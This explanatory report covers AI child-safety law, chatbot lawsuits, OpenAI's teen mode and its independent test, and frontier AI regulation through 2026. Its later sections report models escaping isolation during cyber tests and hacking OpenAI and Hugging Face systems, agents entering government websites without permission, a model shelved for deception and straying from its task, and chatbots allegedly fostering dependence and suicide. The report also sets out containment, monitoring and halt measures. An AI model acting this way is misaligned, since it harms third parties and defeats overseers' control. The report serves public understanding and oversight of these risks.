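A developer can test for fake nudes of adults with volunteers, but no child can consent to a similar test. The American ban on child sexual abuse material covers even safety tests, as Meta had pointed out. A narrow defence protects someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them. A red team that tried 1,000 prompts on a model that failed on 1% of them would have ten illegal images, and more if it tested more thoroughly. Prosecutors might well decline to charge the team, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

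Developers therefore test indirectly. They can send a prohibited request and stop the system before it generates an image. This tests the screening of requests, but not the model or the screening of finished images. They can also test separately whether the model generates adult nudity and whether it generates images of children, and assume that a model that can do both could combine them.

British law posed the same obstacle, because generating an indecent image of a child counts as making one, even to test a safeguard. In November 2025 the government proposed a change to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model can produce this material. The change would also cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate imagery. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed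 it but wanted the tests to be compulsory, because careless developers would not volunteer for them. A British authorisation also does not protect a team working in California.

Better rules on testing would help developers measure how well they protect children, but would have made little difference to the basic failure at xAI, which nine reporters demonstrated legally using photographs of themselves.

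## Lawsuits over chatbots, protection of teenagers and threats of violence, 2026

Jess Asato's lawyers blame xAI's design choices for what Grok did to her photographs. In 2026, families of people who died or fell ill after long conversations with chatbots made a similar argument in American courts. They relied on product liability law, which courts developed for goods such as cars, drugs and power tools.

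### A chatbot as a defective product

In most American states, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, even if it took reasonable care. The families mostly allege a design defect, meaning that the company's design makes every copy dangerous. In California, a plaintiff can prove this by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The two sides then usually argue about whether a safer design was practical. A safer chatbot might end conversations about suicide plans, never claim to have feelings, or remember less about the user.

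Companies reply that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, as it protects a novel or a film. In May 2025, at an early stage of Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the judge declined to accept this argument. The judge also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as missing age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas in its characters' messages. Complaints since then have concentrated on features like memory and a human-like manner. Design and content are hard to separate in a chatbot, though, because a rule against flattering users is a design choice that also controls what the program may say.

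OpenAI has relied more on arguments about misuse and causation. In the Raine case, it pointed to its terms of use and told the court that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death, and that he had shown signs of being at risk for years before he used it. Misuse is a weak defence if the company could have foreseen it, and it is easy to foresee that a teenager might disguise why he is asking about suicide. The argument about causation is stronger because suicide rarely has a single cause, and a jury would have to decide whether the chatbot's part in it was substantial.

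No court has yet found after a trial that a chatbot caused a death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and others from families in Colorado, New York and Texas, without publishing the terms. The May 2025 ruling therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary view, which other courts may follow or ignore.

### The cases of 2026

Other plaintiffs soon followed. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reported that Kentucky was the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) described suits by Florida and by families from Canada. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October. Everything in the last column is an allegation.

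| Who sued | Whom | When | What they allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Character.AI | January | The app preyed on children and led them to harm themselves |
| Joel Gavalas | Google | March | Gemini drew his son into a delusion and encouraged his suicide |
| Seven families from Tumbler Ridge | OpenAI and Sam Altman | April | ChatGPT was complicit in a school shooting |
| Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | June | The company ignored risks to minors, and ChatGPT helped mass shooters |
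| Family of Mathias Habib, 15 | OpenAI | October | ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom |
| Mariah Hill and Garrett Works | OpenAI | October | Months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused psychosis |

The Kentucky Attorney General also alleges in the complaint that, after Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors, they could still use its Stories feature to set up explicit and romantic scenes between characters.

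Jonathan Gavalas was 36, so his father's suit against Google does not depend on protecting children. According to the complaint, Gemini presented itself as his wife, sent him on imaginary missions, including an attack near Miami's airport, and finally told him that he could join it by dying. Google replied that Gemini had made clear it was AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. Both accounts could be true of the same long conversation, as in the Raine case.

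The Habib plaintiffs seem to expect OpenAI to argue that earlier problems caused Mathias's death. Tech Justice Law stresses in its announcement that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional reason for his death. If a court accepts that, OpenAI will find the argument harder to make. But the announcement gives only the plaintiffs' account and does not quote the conversations.

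The lawyers expect the three October cases to join the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, a group of similar suits that one San Francisco court handles together. The Raines sued in the same court, and their case has not produced a verdict. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules. Juries can award much larger damages for deliberate misconduct than for carelessness. The Raines say that ChatGPT originally had to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that before GPT-4o's launch OpenAI instructed it to stay in such conversations. OpenAI could answer that refusing to talk to a suicidal person is itself dangerous, as many clinicians believe.

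### The end of GPT-4o

Many of these suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which, given ChatGPT's size, probably meant hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them signed petitions and protested as strongly as they had in August 2025, but this time OpenAI did not give in.

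OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because few people used it, and did not mention the lawsuits. The explanation is believable, since running an old model for so few people costs money. The lawsuits gave OpenAI another reason, because anyone harmed by GPT-4o after months of published complaints would have had a stronger case. OpenAI had also added settings for warmth and enthusiasm to newer models because customers who missed GPT-4o wanted a more affectionate chatbot, even while grieving families were suing over one.

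### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In its public statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs first, then possible liability from lawsuits and dealings with regulators.

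Judging by its accounts, Character.ai's costs alone would probably have been enough to bankrupt it. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, took figures from a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing, about $7 million a month, and $19.7 million on staff. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so even its best month would not have covered the computing. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, despite having already switched to cheaper hardware and open-weight models.

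The ban on teenagers' chats makes little difference to this, because under-18s were about a tenth of users, and a tenth of the highest monthly revenue is roughly $0.5 million. Adams said that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy. The suits may also have deterred investors, whose money keeps other unprofitable AI companies in business, but the filings quoted in these reports do not show that.

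Lawsuits may have influenced Character.AI's decision to sell itself through Chapter 11, where a buyer can usually take what it buys free of old claims. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported debts of more than $50 million and a first bid of $20 million from Disney, which had demanded a year earlier that the app stop using its characters. The court approved the rules for an auction on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If no buyer wants to keep the app running, it will close. Dozens of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and the privacy of users' data, including years of intimate conversations.

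### Two shootings and the police

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read the accused student's conversations with ChatGPT. Uthmeier alleged that the chatbot had advised him on a weapon, ammunition, and where and when he would find the most people. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged a crime. It also said it had found the account after the shooting and passed the information to the police.

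A filter that judges one message at a time would have trouble with such a conversation, because many students ask when a campus building is busy and many hunters ask about ammunition. To get a conviction, prosecutors would normally also have to prove that somebody at the company meant to help, which is much harder than proving a design defect. Florida's civil suit in June does not require that proof.

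OpenAI knew more in advance about the second case. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI's automated review had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 for descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company decided that the messages did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, its standard for contacting the police. It closed the account, and the attacker later opened another.

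Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI within days of the report. Before the end of February, the company told them it had loosened its standard for reporting conversations, which no longer had to reveal a target, a method and a time. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, help from mental health experts in difficult cases, and better detection of banned users who return. It said it would have reported the June account under the new rules.

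The shooting and the outcry over it clearly caused this change. OpenAI cited the case, acted within weeks, and had no commercial reason to report more of its customers. Altman apologised to the families. Seven of them sued OpenAI in April, and British Columbia has also sued the company. Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the home over mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned.

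The privacy objection to reporting users to the police is that people tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, and that most violent talk is fiction, anger or a symptom of illness. Someone with frightening intrusive thoughts may stop asking for help if doing so could lead to a visit from armed police. OpenAI accepted part of this argument in 2025, when it said it did not report users at risk of suicide to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

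As with the detectors for machine-written text, false alarms would far outnumber real cases. If 1,000 of a billion weekly users were planning an attack, a classifier that caught 900 of them and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the others would flag about 100,000 harmless people, or 111 for every attacker it caught. Human reviewers can remove most of the mistakes, but they see only the conversation, whereas a therapist deciding whether to warn someone knows the patient and can ask another question.

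Setting the standard too high is also risky, because reviewers can miss real threats. In August 2026 a Massachusetts district attorney charged a 17-year-old with murdering his mother and brother. The prosecutor's office said the teenager had earlier discussed with ChatGPT "theoretical ideas or fantasies" about killing his family. A reviewer who read those conversations at the time might reasonably have taken them for fiction.

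### How age prediction works

OpenAI asks users their age at sign-up, and since January 2026 it has also used a model to predict whether they are under 18. The prediction is based on how old the account is, what times of day the person uses it, how they use it, what they talk about and the age they gave. If the model predicts that the user is probably a minor, ChatGPT applies its rules for teenagers. An adult can undo this by proving their age to an outside company.

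The model can classify a teenager as an adult or an adult as a teenager. Suppose people have registered 10 million accounts as adults, but teenagers own 5% of them.

| Setting | Teenagers found | Teenagers missed | Adults wrongly restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: finds 90% of teenagers, flags 5% of adults | 450,000 | 50,000 | 475,000 |
| Lenient: finds 70% of teenagers, flags 1% of adults | 350,000 | 150,000 | 95,000 |

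These error rates are invented. With the cautious setting, more than half of the people moved to the teenage rules are adults. They must accept a restricted chatbot or submit a selfie or an identity document, so better protection for children means less privacy for some adults. A teenager whom the model mistakes for an adult gets the adult version and has no other protection unless the parents have linked an account.

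### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI combined its rules for minors under a single name, ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users aged 13 to 17 enter this version automatically if they state their age or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The version is a set of instructions, classifiers and settings around the ordinary model. It reduces sexual and violent content, suggests breaks and steers homework questions towards Study mode, which gives hints instead of answers. Parents who link their account can now set hours when Study mode is on by default. OpenAI also promised to extend parental alerts, which covered suicide, self-harm and violence, to eating disorders.

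Under the new rules, which also block romantic role-play, ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence in teenagers or imply that it has feelings. Garcia complained in 2024 that Character.AI was designed to do both.

Outside pressure explains the protective features of ChatGPT for Teens fairly well. The alerts grew out of the controls that OpenAI announced a week after the Raines sued, and Florida had accused the company in June of giving parents no oversight. The study features, which OpenAI announced together with an education partnership, look more like an attempt to win over parents and schools. At the launch, Engadget reported in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that all the experts it interviewed wanted extensive independent tests before recommending the product.

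### The independent test

Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families, published such a test on 7 October. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, had already tried ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August, and it repeated the same prompts after the launch, using more than 4,000 in total. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safer. The institute gives extra weight to rare but severe harms, so the rating is not an average.

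Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally gave sound answers about eating disorders, for example by declining to help a girl hide her behaviour from her mother. The institute's summary lists failures in five areas:

- Parents of users on new accounts received no alerts about explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.
- ChatGPT often failed to refer a user in crisis to a hotline or a professional.
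- It still talked like a friend.
- Teenagers could easily get out of Study mode.
- Age prediction did not recognise testers who behaved like children on adult accounts.

Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a referral to professional help. The table shows how often ChatGPT's answers to those 201 contained each kind of help.

| Help in the answer | Before the launch | After |
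|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A particular kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any of these, or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The often-repeated finding that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals comes from the 74% figure. It had missed almost as many before the launch, and the difference of about six prompts could be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is more convincing. They dropped from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, though they rose from 4% to 58% for drug use. ChatGPT also recommended crisis help in 27 of 30 answers about attention deficit disorder where the psychiatrists saw no need for it. Users who see a hotline number that often may stop reading it.

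The answers also became shorter but harder to read, rising from about an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level. Before the launch, nearly all the answers to the 201 prompts contained a question, often to check whether the user was safe, but afterwards only 13% contained one.

Teen mode may not have caused these changes, because OpenAI could have altered the underlying model between July and September. The institute acknowledges this and says that it did not measure how often its reviewers agreed with one another.

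In its test of friendly talk, a tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much. ChatGPT's reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me" before the launch, and again after it, despite the new rule against encouraging dependence.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI said that the test did not reflect how its safeguards work in practice. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's responses, the most important of which concerns the alerts. The institute had created more than a dozen linked accounts and discussed a crisis on each for between a few minutes and an hour, without triggering an alert. OpenAI replied that linking takes several hours to complete and that most of these conversations took place before then. The institute found that it had linked some accounts for longer than the three hours OpenAI specified and others for less, but it did not publish how many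 of each.

The institute concluded that alerts depend on weeks of worrying conversations and not on how serious a message is, but its own results leave room for doubt. On one older account, alerts arrived within an hour of the conversation, so the system can react quickly once the accounts are linked. On another, one alert came three days after the first serious message, which a linking delay of a few hours cannot explain. OpenAI mentioned the three-hour linking delay on its help page only after the test, so parents had no reason to suspect a gap before then.

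The disagreement over age prediction is also partly about how long the system takes. For seven days, testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talked about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teenage version. OpenAI says that the system needs several signals and up to two weeks, and that it adds some weaker protections in the meantime. The test was too short to show whether the system would have switched the accounts within two weeks, but it does show that a 13-year-old can spend a week with the adult version after stating their age. That seems hard to defend when the chatbot's replies show that it registered the age.

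A student can leave ChatGPT's Study mode and get the answer by deleting a short tag at the start of a message. When testers did this, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. OpenAI said it allowed this deliberately. The problem is much less serious than a missed suicide risk, but parents who set study hours may expect that their children can't bypass them.

OpenAI cited its own unpublished data showing that hotline information appeared more often for under-18s during the period. This is compatible with the test, because the overall number can rise while hotlines disappear from the conversations that most need them. ABC News noted in *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. This funding is unlikely to explain such a harsh verdict.

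The test also shows a limit of system cards. OpenAI now publishes scores for how its models answer difficult prompts from minors about self-harm, eating disorders, violence and similar subjects. Most of the failures Common Sense Media found were in parts of the product outside the model, such as the alerts, age estimate and study schedule, which a test of the model's answers would not cover.

### What the laws require

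California's law on companion chatbots, the first detailed one, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must:

- tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- keep and publish a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis service
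- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from those minors
- report to the state each year, from July 2027, on how often they referred users to crisis services

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York had already begun requiring a similar suicide-prevention procedure and similar reminders in November 2025, and Washington and Oregon passed their own laws in 2026.

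The California law requires a procedure but sets no success rate, so OpenAI could comply even as the share of answers with a hotline fell, as it did in Common Sense Media's test eight months after the law took effect. The strictest duties also apply only to users the operator knows are minors, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companion chatbots for children if the company could foresee that they might encourage self-harm. He feared the bill would amount to banning minors from chatbots altogether.

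*It's Time for Accountability* (30 November 2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, points out that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for harm to children. It proposes a duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would also have to test for such harm and publish the results.

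One argument for a general duty is that companies can quietly withdraw voluntary safeguards when they become inconvenient. Another is that teenagers can switch from a chatbot with strong safeguards to one with weak ones, so a rule has to cover both. A general duty would also cover features that legislators have not thought of, whereas California's list of reminders will become outdated. The group believes that required tests would probably have revealed ChatGPT's missed referrals before launch, which is plausible because the institute found them with a few hundred prompts.

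The main weakness is that nobody would know exactly what "reasonable" means until courts had decided several cases. In the meantime, a cautious company might demand identity documents from everyone or refuse to discuss suicide with teenagers at all. Published tests with agreed questions would reduce that uncertainty. Lawsuits alone also leave a gap, because a family that wins against a bankrupt company may collect very little, and a new owner could keep using Character.AI's technology.

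## Government testing, outside assessors and delayed releases, 2025 to 2026

California and the European Union legally require developers of the largest models to take some steps before release, while the US federal government relies on developers' promises. No federal law makes American companies test chatbots for harm to children.

| | Status | What a developer does before release | Who can enforce it |
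|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Law since 1 January 2026 | Publishes a safety framework, follows it, and publishes a report with each new model | State attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Law since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Tests the most capable models and reduces "systemic" risks | European Commission, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
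| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the act | Follows detailed steps for testing and reporting | Nobody directly, but the Commission enforces the act behind it |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary since June 2026 | May give the government access for up to 30 days | Nobody |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Voluntary since 29 September 2026 | Sets up internal controls, outside evaluation and board oversight | Nobody |

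### What the two laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's act in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm and required them to hire outside auditors. The new act includes neither rule, but it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and explain how far outsiders took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days and regularly send it a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

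A company can therefore write a modest framework and comply with it. But the attorney general can sue a company that breaks a promise in its published framework, which was never possible with the promises made to the White House in 2023 or in Seoul in 2024.

The EU's act goes further, because developers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce that risk whether or not they have promised to. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and, as a last resort, order it off the European market. Most large developers signed the code of practice. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the act binds both companies anyway. The code asks signatories to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

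Both laws use the amount of computing that went into training to decide which models to cover. California's threshold is 10^26 operations. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. A common estimate for a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, enough for the EU's rules to apply but not California's.

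Image generators usually need far less computation. Stability AI reported that training Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. At 10^14 useful operations a second, that is about 5 × 10^22 operations, one two-thousandth of the Californian threshold. A specialised image generator can seriously harm the people it depicts while staying far below both limits.

### Early access for the US government

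President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, seventeen months after repealing Biden's order on AI safety. The text, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary process within 60 days:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this from classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
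2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that banks or power companies, for example, can repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool.

The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), earlier drafts included a request for 90 days of access. PPC Land cites a consultant's account that Trump put off signing that version after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, an investor who has advised him on AI. These objections led to a shorter government review.

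Thirty days may be enough to run a prepared set of cyber tests, but one person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities took two months to find. The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that major developers could decline to take part and that officials could define covered models too narrowly. It noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so a company that refuses to cooperate could still face government intervention.

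The government did not publish the framework when it was due in August. Fortune (2026) reported that companies with open-weight models did not know whether they could submit them, and that some feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Submitted models would reportedly stay in high-security environments that limited access even for the developer's own staff. Such limits would reduce the risk from using an unreleased model internally, a risk many earlier proposals had ignored. On 9 September a group of organisations used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to release the document. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model on them, but secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who may take part.

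### The White House commitment of September 2026

On 29 September Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, which made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

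The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to outside evaluation and to an independent board committee that would review reports on these controls. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism.

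The 2023 commitments focused on red teaming and reports for new models. The board committee is a useful addition because it could keep checking a company between releases. But the document sets no deadline for creating one, and a committee can only review what managers send it.

A signatory could make these promises binding by writing them into the framework it publishes under California's law, but it doesn't have to. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might also be able to act against a signatory that falsely claims to have kept the promises. Duball noticed that Trump left the commission out when he listed agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

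Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that the signatories' allies and executives already read the pact differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. The pact's text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, which allows both readings.

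### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

The commitment followed an incident in July, when OpenAI tested unreleased models for cyber risks with some safeguards turned down to find the most they could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

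On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause because it believed its guardrails prevented such behaviour. Both companies were already releasing some models to selected partners first.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had also disclosed cases in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

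On 28 September OpenAI confirmed it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The model was more persistent than earlier ones in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Reuters, reported that it was more deceptive and had more difficulty staying within its assigned task.

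Persistence is useful in an agent, except when someone has put an obstacle in its way on purpose. If a user asks an agent to repair a program and the files it needs are locked, a less persistent model gives up or asks for permission, while a more persistent one may look for a colleague's password. Training that rewards only finished repairs favours the more persistent model, and a test that counts only finished repairs will rank it higher.

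OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited weeks longer than planned. A delay of that length still hurts a company whose rivals release models every few weeks.

OpenAI's own findings best explain both the September pause and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The company gave them as its reason, the changes followed quickly, and no regulator had ordered either step. But the July hack had made the same kind of failure public, and GPT-6.1's delay became known a day before the White House meeting. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had pushed for faster testing and ignored staff warnings about security months before the hack. Internal warnings alone had evidently not been enough, but OpenAI stopped a release over similar warnings after the hack had hurt another company and made headlines.

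### Safety cases and release reviews

On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on them. OpenAI wants documentation of this kind before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it describes full safety cases as an aspiration because each more capable model may behave in ways nobody predicted.

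A red team reports the failures it found. A safety case has to explain why the remaining failures would not lead to serious harm. For a training run, a much simplified version might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no route to the internet | Inspection of the network, and attempts by a capable model to get out | A route that neither the inspectors nor the model found |
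| Staff would notice an attempt | Staged escapes that the monitors have to detect | A real attempt that looks unlike the staged ones |
| Staff could stop the run in time | Timed drills | Damage done before the order takes effect |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards the company had in place by then. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break the containment. A central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast for a large computing cluster, but 1,000 copies of an agent, each issuing a command every five seconds, could issue 7,000 commands in that time. The halt works best when the model is also cut off from anything it could damage.

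OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release to the public. Research models stay in isolated environments. OpenAI tests a model's alignment before employees can use it, then monitors it closely. At public release, the company adds protections against misuse by any of its millions of users. OpenAI says these stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

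The review before staff use fills a gap, because a model with access to company code and computers can do damage even if no outside customer uses it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers some internal use, where a model might get around human oversight.

The quality of a safety case depends on who challenges it, because the team that wants to continue a training run usually knows the most about it and will naturally look for evidence that the run is safe. In aviation, a regulator can reject the safety case, whereas OpenAI makes the final decision itself.

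### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outsiders observe this work closely. Anthropic described its arrangement in "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), and OpenAI described its own in "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six staff of the non-profit METR | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
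| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, and it can ask for a delay |
| Other evaluators | Less access and more limited rights to publish | Not part of this arrangement |

METR seems to have broader access at Anthropic than outside assessors have at OpenAI. Someone who can read internal messages and attend meetings may notice a problem that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI works with more organisations, which have different skills. Apollo Research, for instance, looks for deception by models, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. But an agreed scope lets the company influence what an assessor examines.

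OpenAI's right to ask for a delay in publication matters most around a launch. If an assessor finds a fault a week before release and OpenAI asks for two months to fix it, customers may use the model for most of that time without knowing about the fault. Delaying a report of a security hole protects the public, because the report would tell attackers where to look, but delaying a finding that the company rushed its tests mainly protects the company.

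Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but METR has less independence and power. A bank cannot remove its examiners, who are backed by a government agency with legal powers, whereas METR works inside Anthropic by invitation. METR has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, which makes it more independent, but it still relies on them for access. It now also works inside two rivals, so it can compare their practices but has more to lose if it publishes something damaging. Anthropic has invested in the start-up Goodfire, so one of OpenAI's assessors is partly owned by a competitor.

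### What a rigorous audit would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, set out a stricter standard. Brundage had led policy research at OpenAI and later founded an institute for AI auditing. The paper defines an audit as outsiders using deep and secure access to a company's private information to check whether its safety claims are true and its practices meet relevant standards. Testing one finished model cannot establish this, because much of the risk depends on how the company stores its weights, uses its models internally and responds to warnings.

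Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and must trust much of what the company tells them. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously and could detect deliberate deception. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The upper levels need methods that do not yet exist.

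Suppose OpenAI tells an auditor that no frontier training run has internet access. The auditor could read the policy and interview the engineers. A better check would be to inspect, without warning, the network settings on machines the auditor chose. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to know that the company had no undisclosed machines, which requires an independent record of all its computing.

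METR's access at Anthropic probably allows it to do the second kind of check, and to repeat it because its staff stay there. Neither company has announced anything close to the third. Auditors also have no common standard to apply. Each company writes its own framework, so an honest auditor could confirm that a developer had fully complied with weak rules.

### Which harms these rules leave out

Most of these measures deal with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. California's act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or other serious crime committed by a model without real human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The executive order covers only models' cyber abilities.

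| | Sexual images of real people | Deception of the public | Emotional harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier act | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Not a named risk | Yes, as harmful manipulation | Not a named risk |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No | No |
| Joint Commitment | Not in its reported terms | Not in its reported terms | Not in its reported terms |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Depends on the agreed scope | Depends on the agreed scope | Depends on the agreed scope |

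Grok's roughly 3 million sexualised images would not have met California's definition, because they came from many separate requests and did not involve any of the listed dangers. A chatbot that drew thousands of teenagers away from their friends would not meet it either. The EU's code is broader and covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also directs companies to look for other risks to public health and fundamental rights. But it describes manipulation as a strategic attempt to influence large populations or important decision-makers, and that description is a poor fit for a chatbot that flatters a lonely user because flattery earned good ratings.

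"Deception" can mean a model misleading its own developers or users, or a person using a model to mislead others. The alignment tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed check for the first kind. They would not show whether somebody could use the model to make a convincing fake of an election official.

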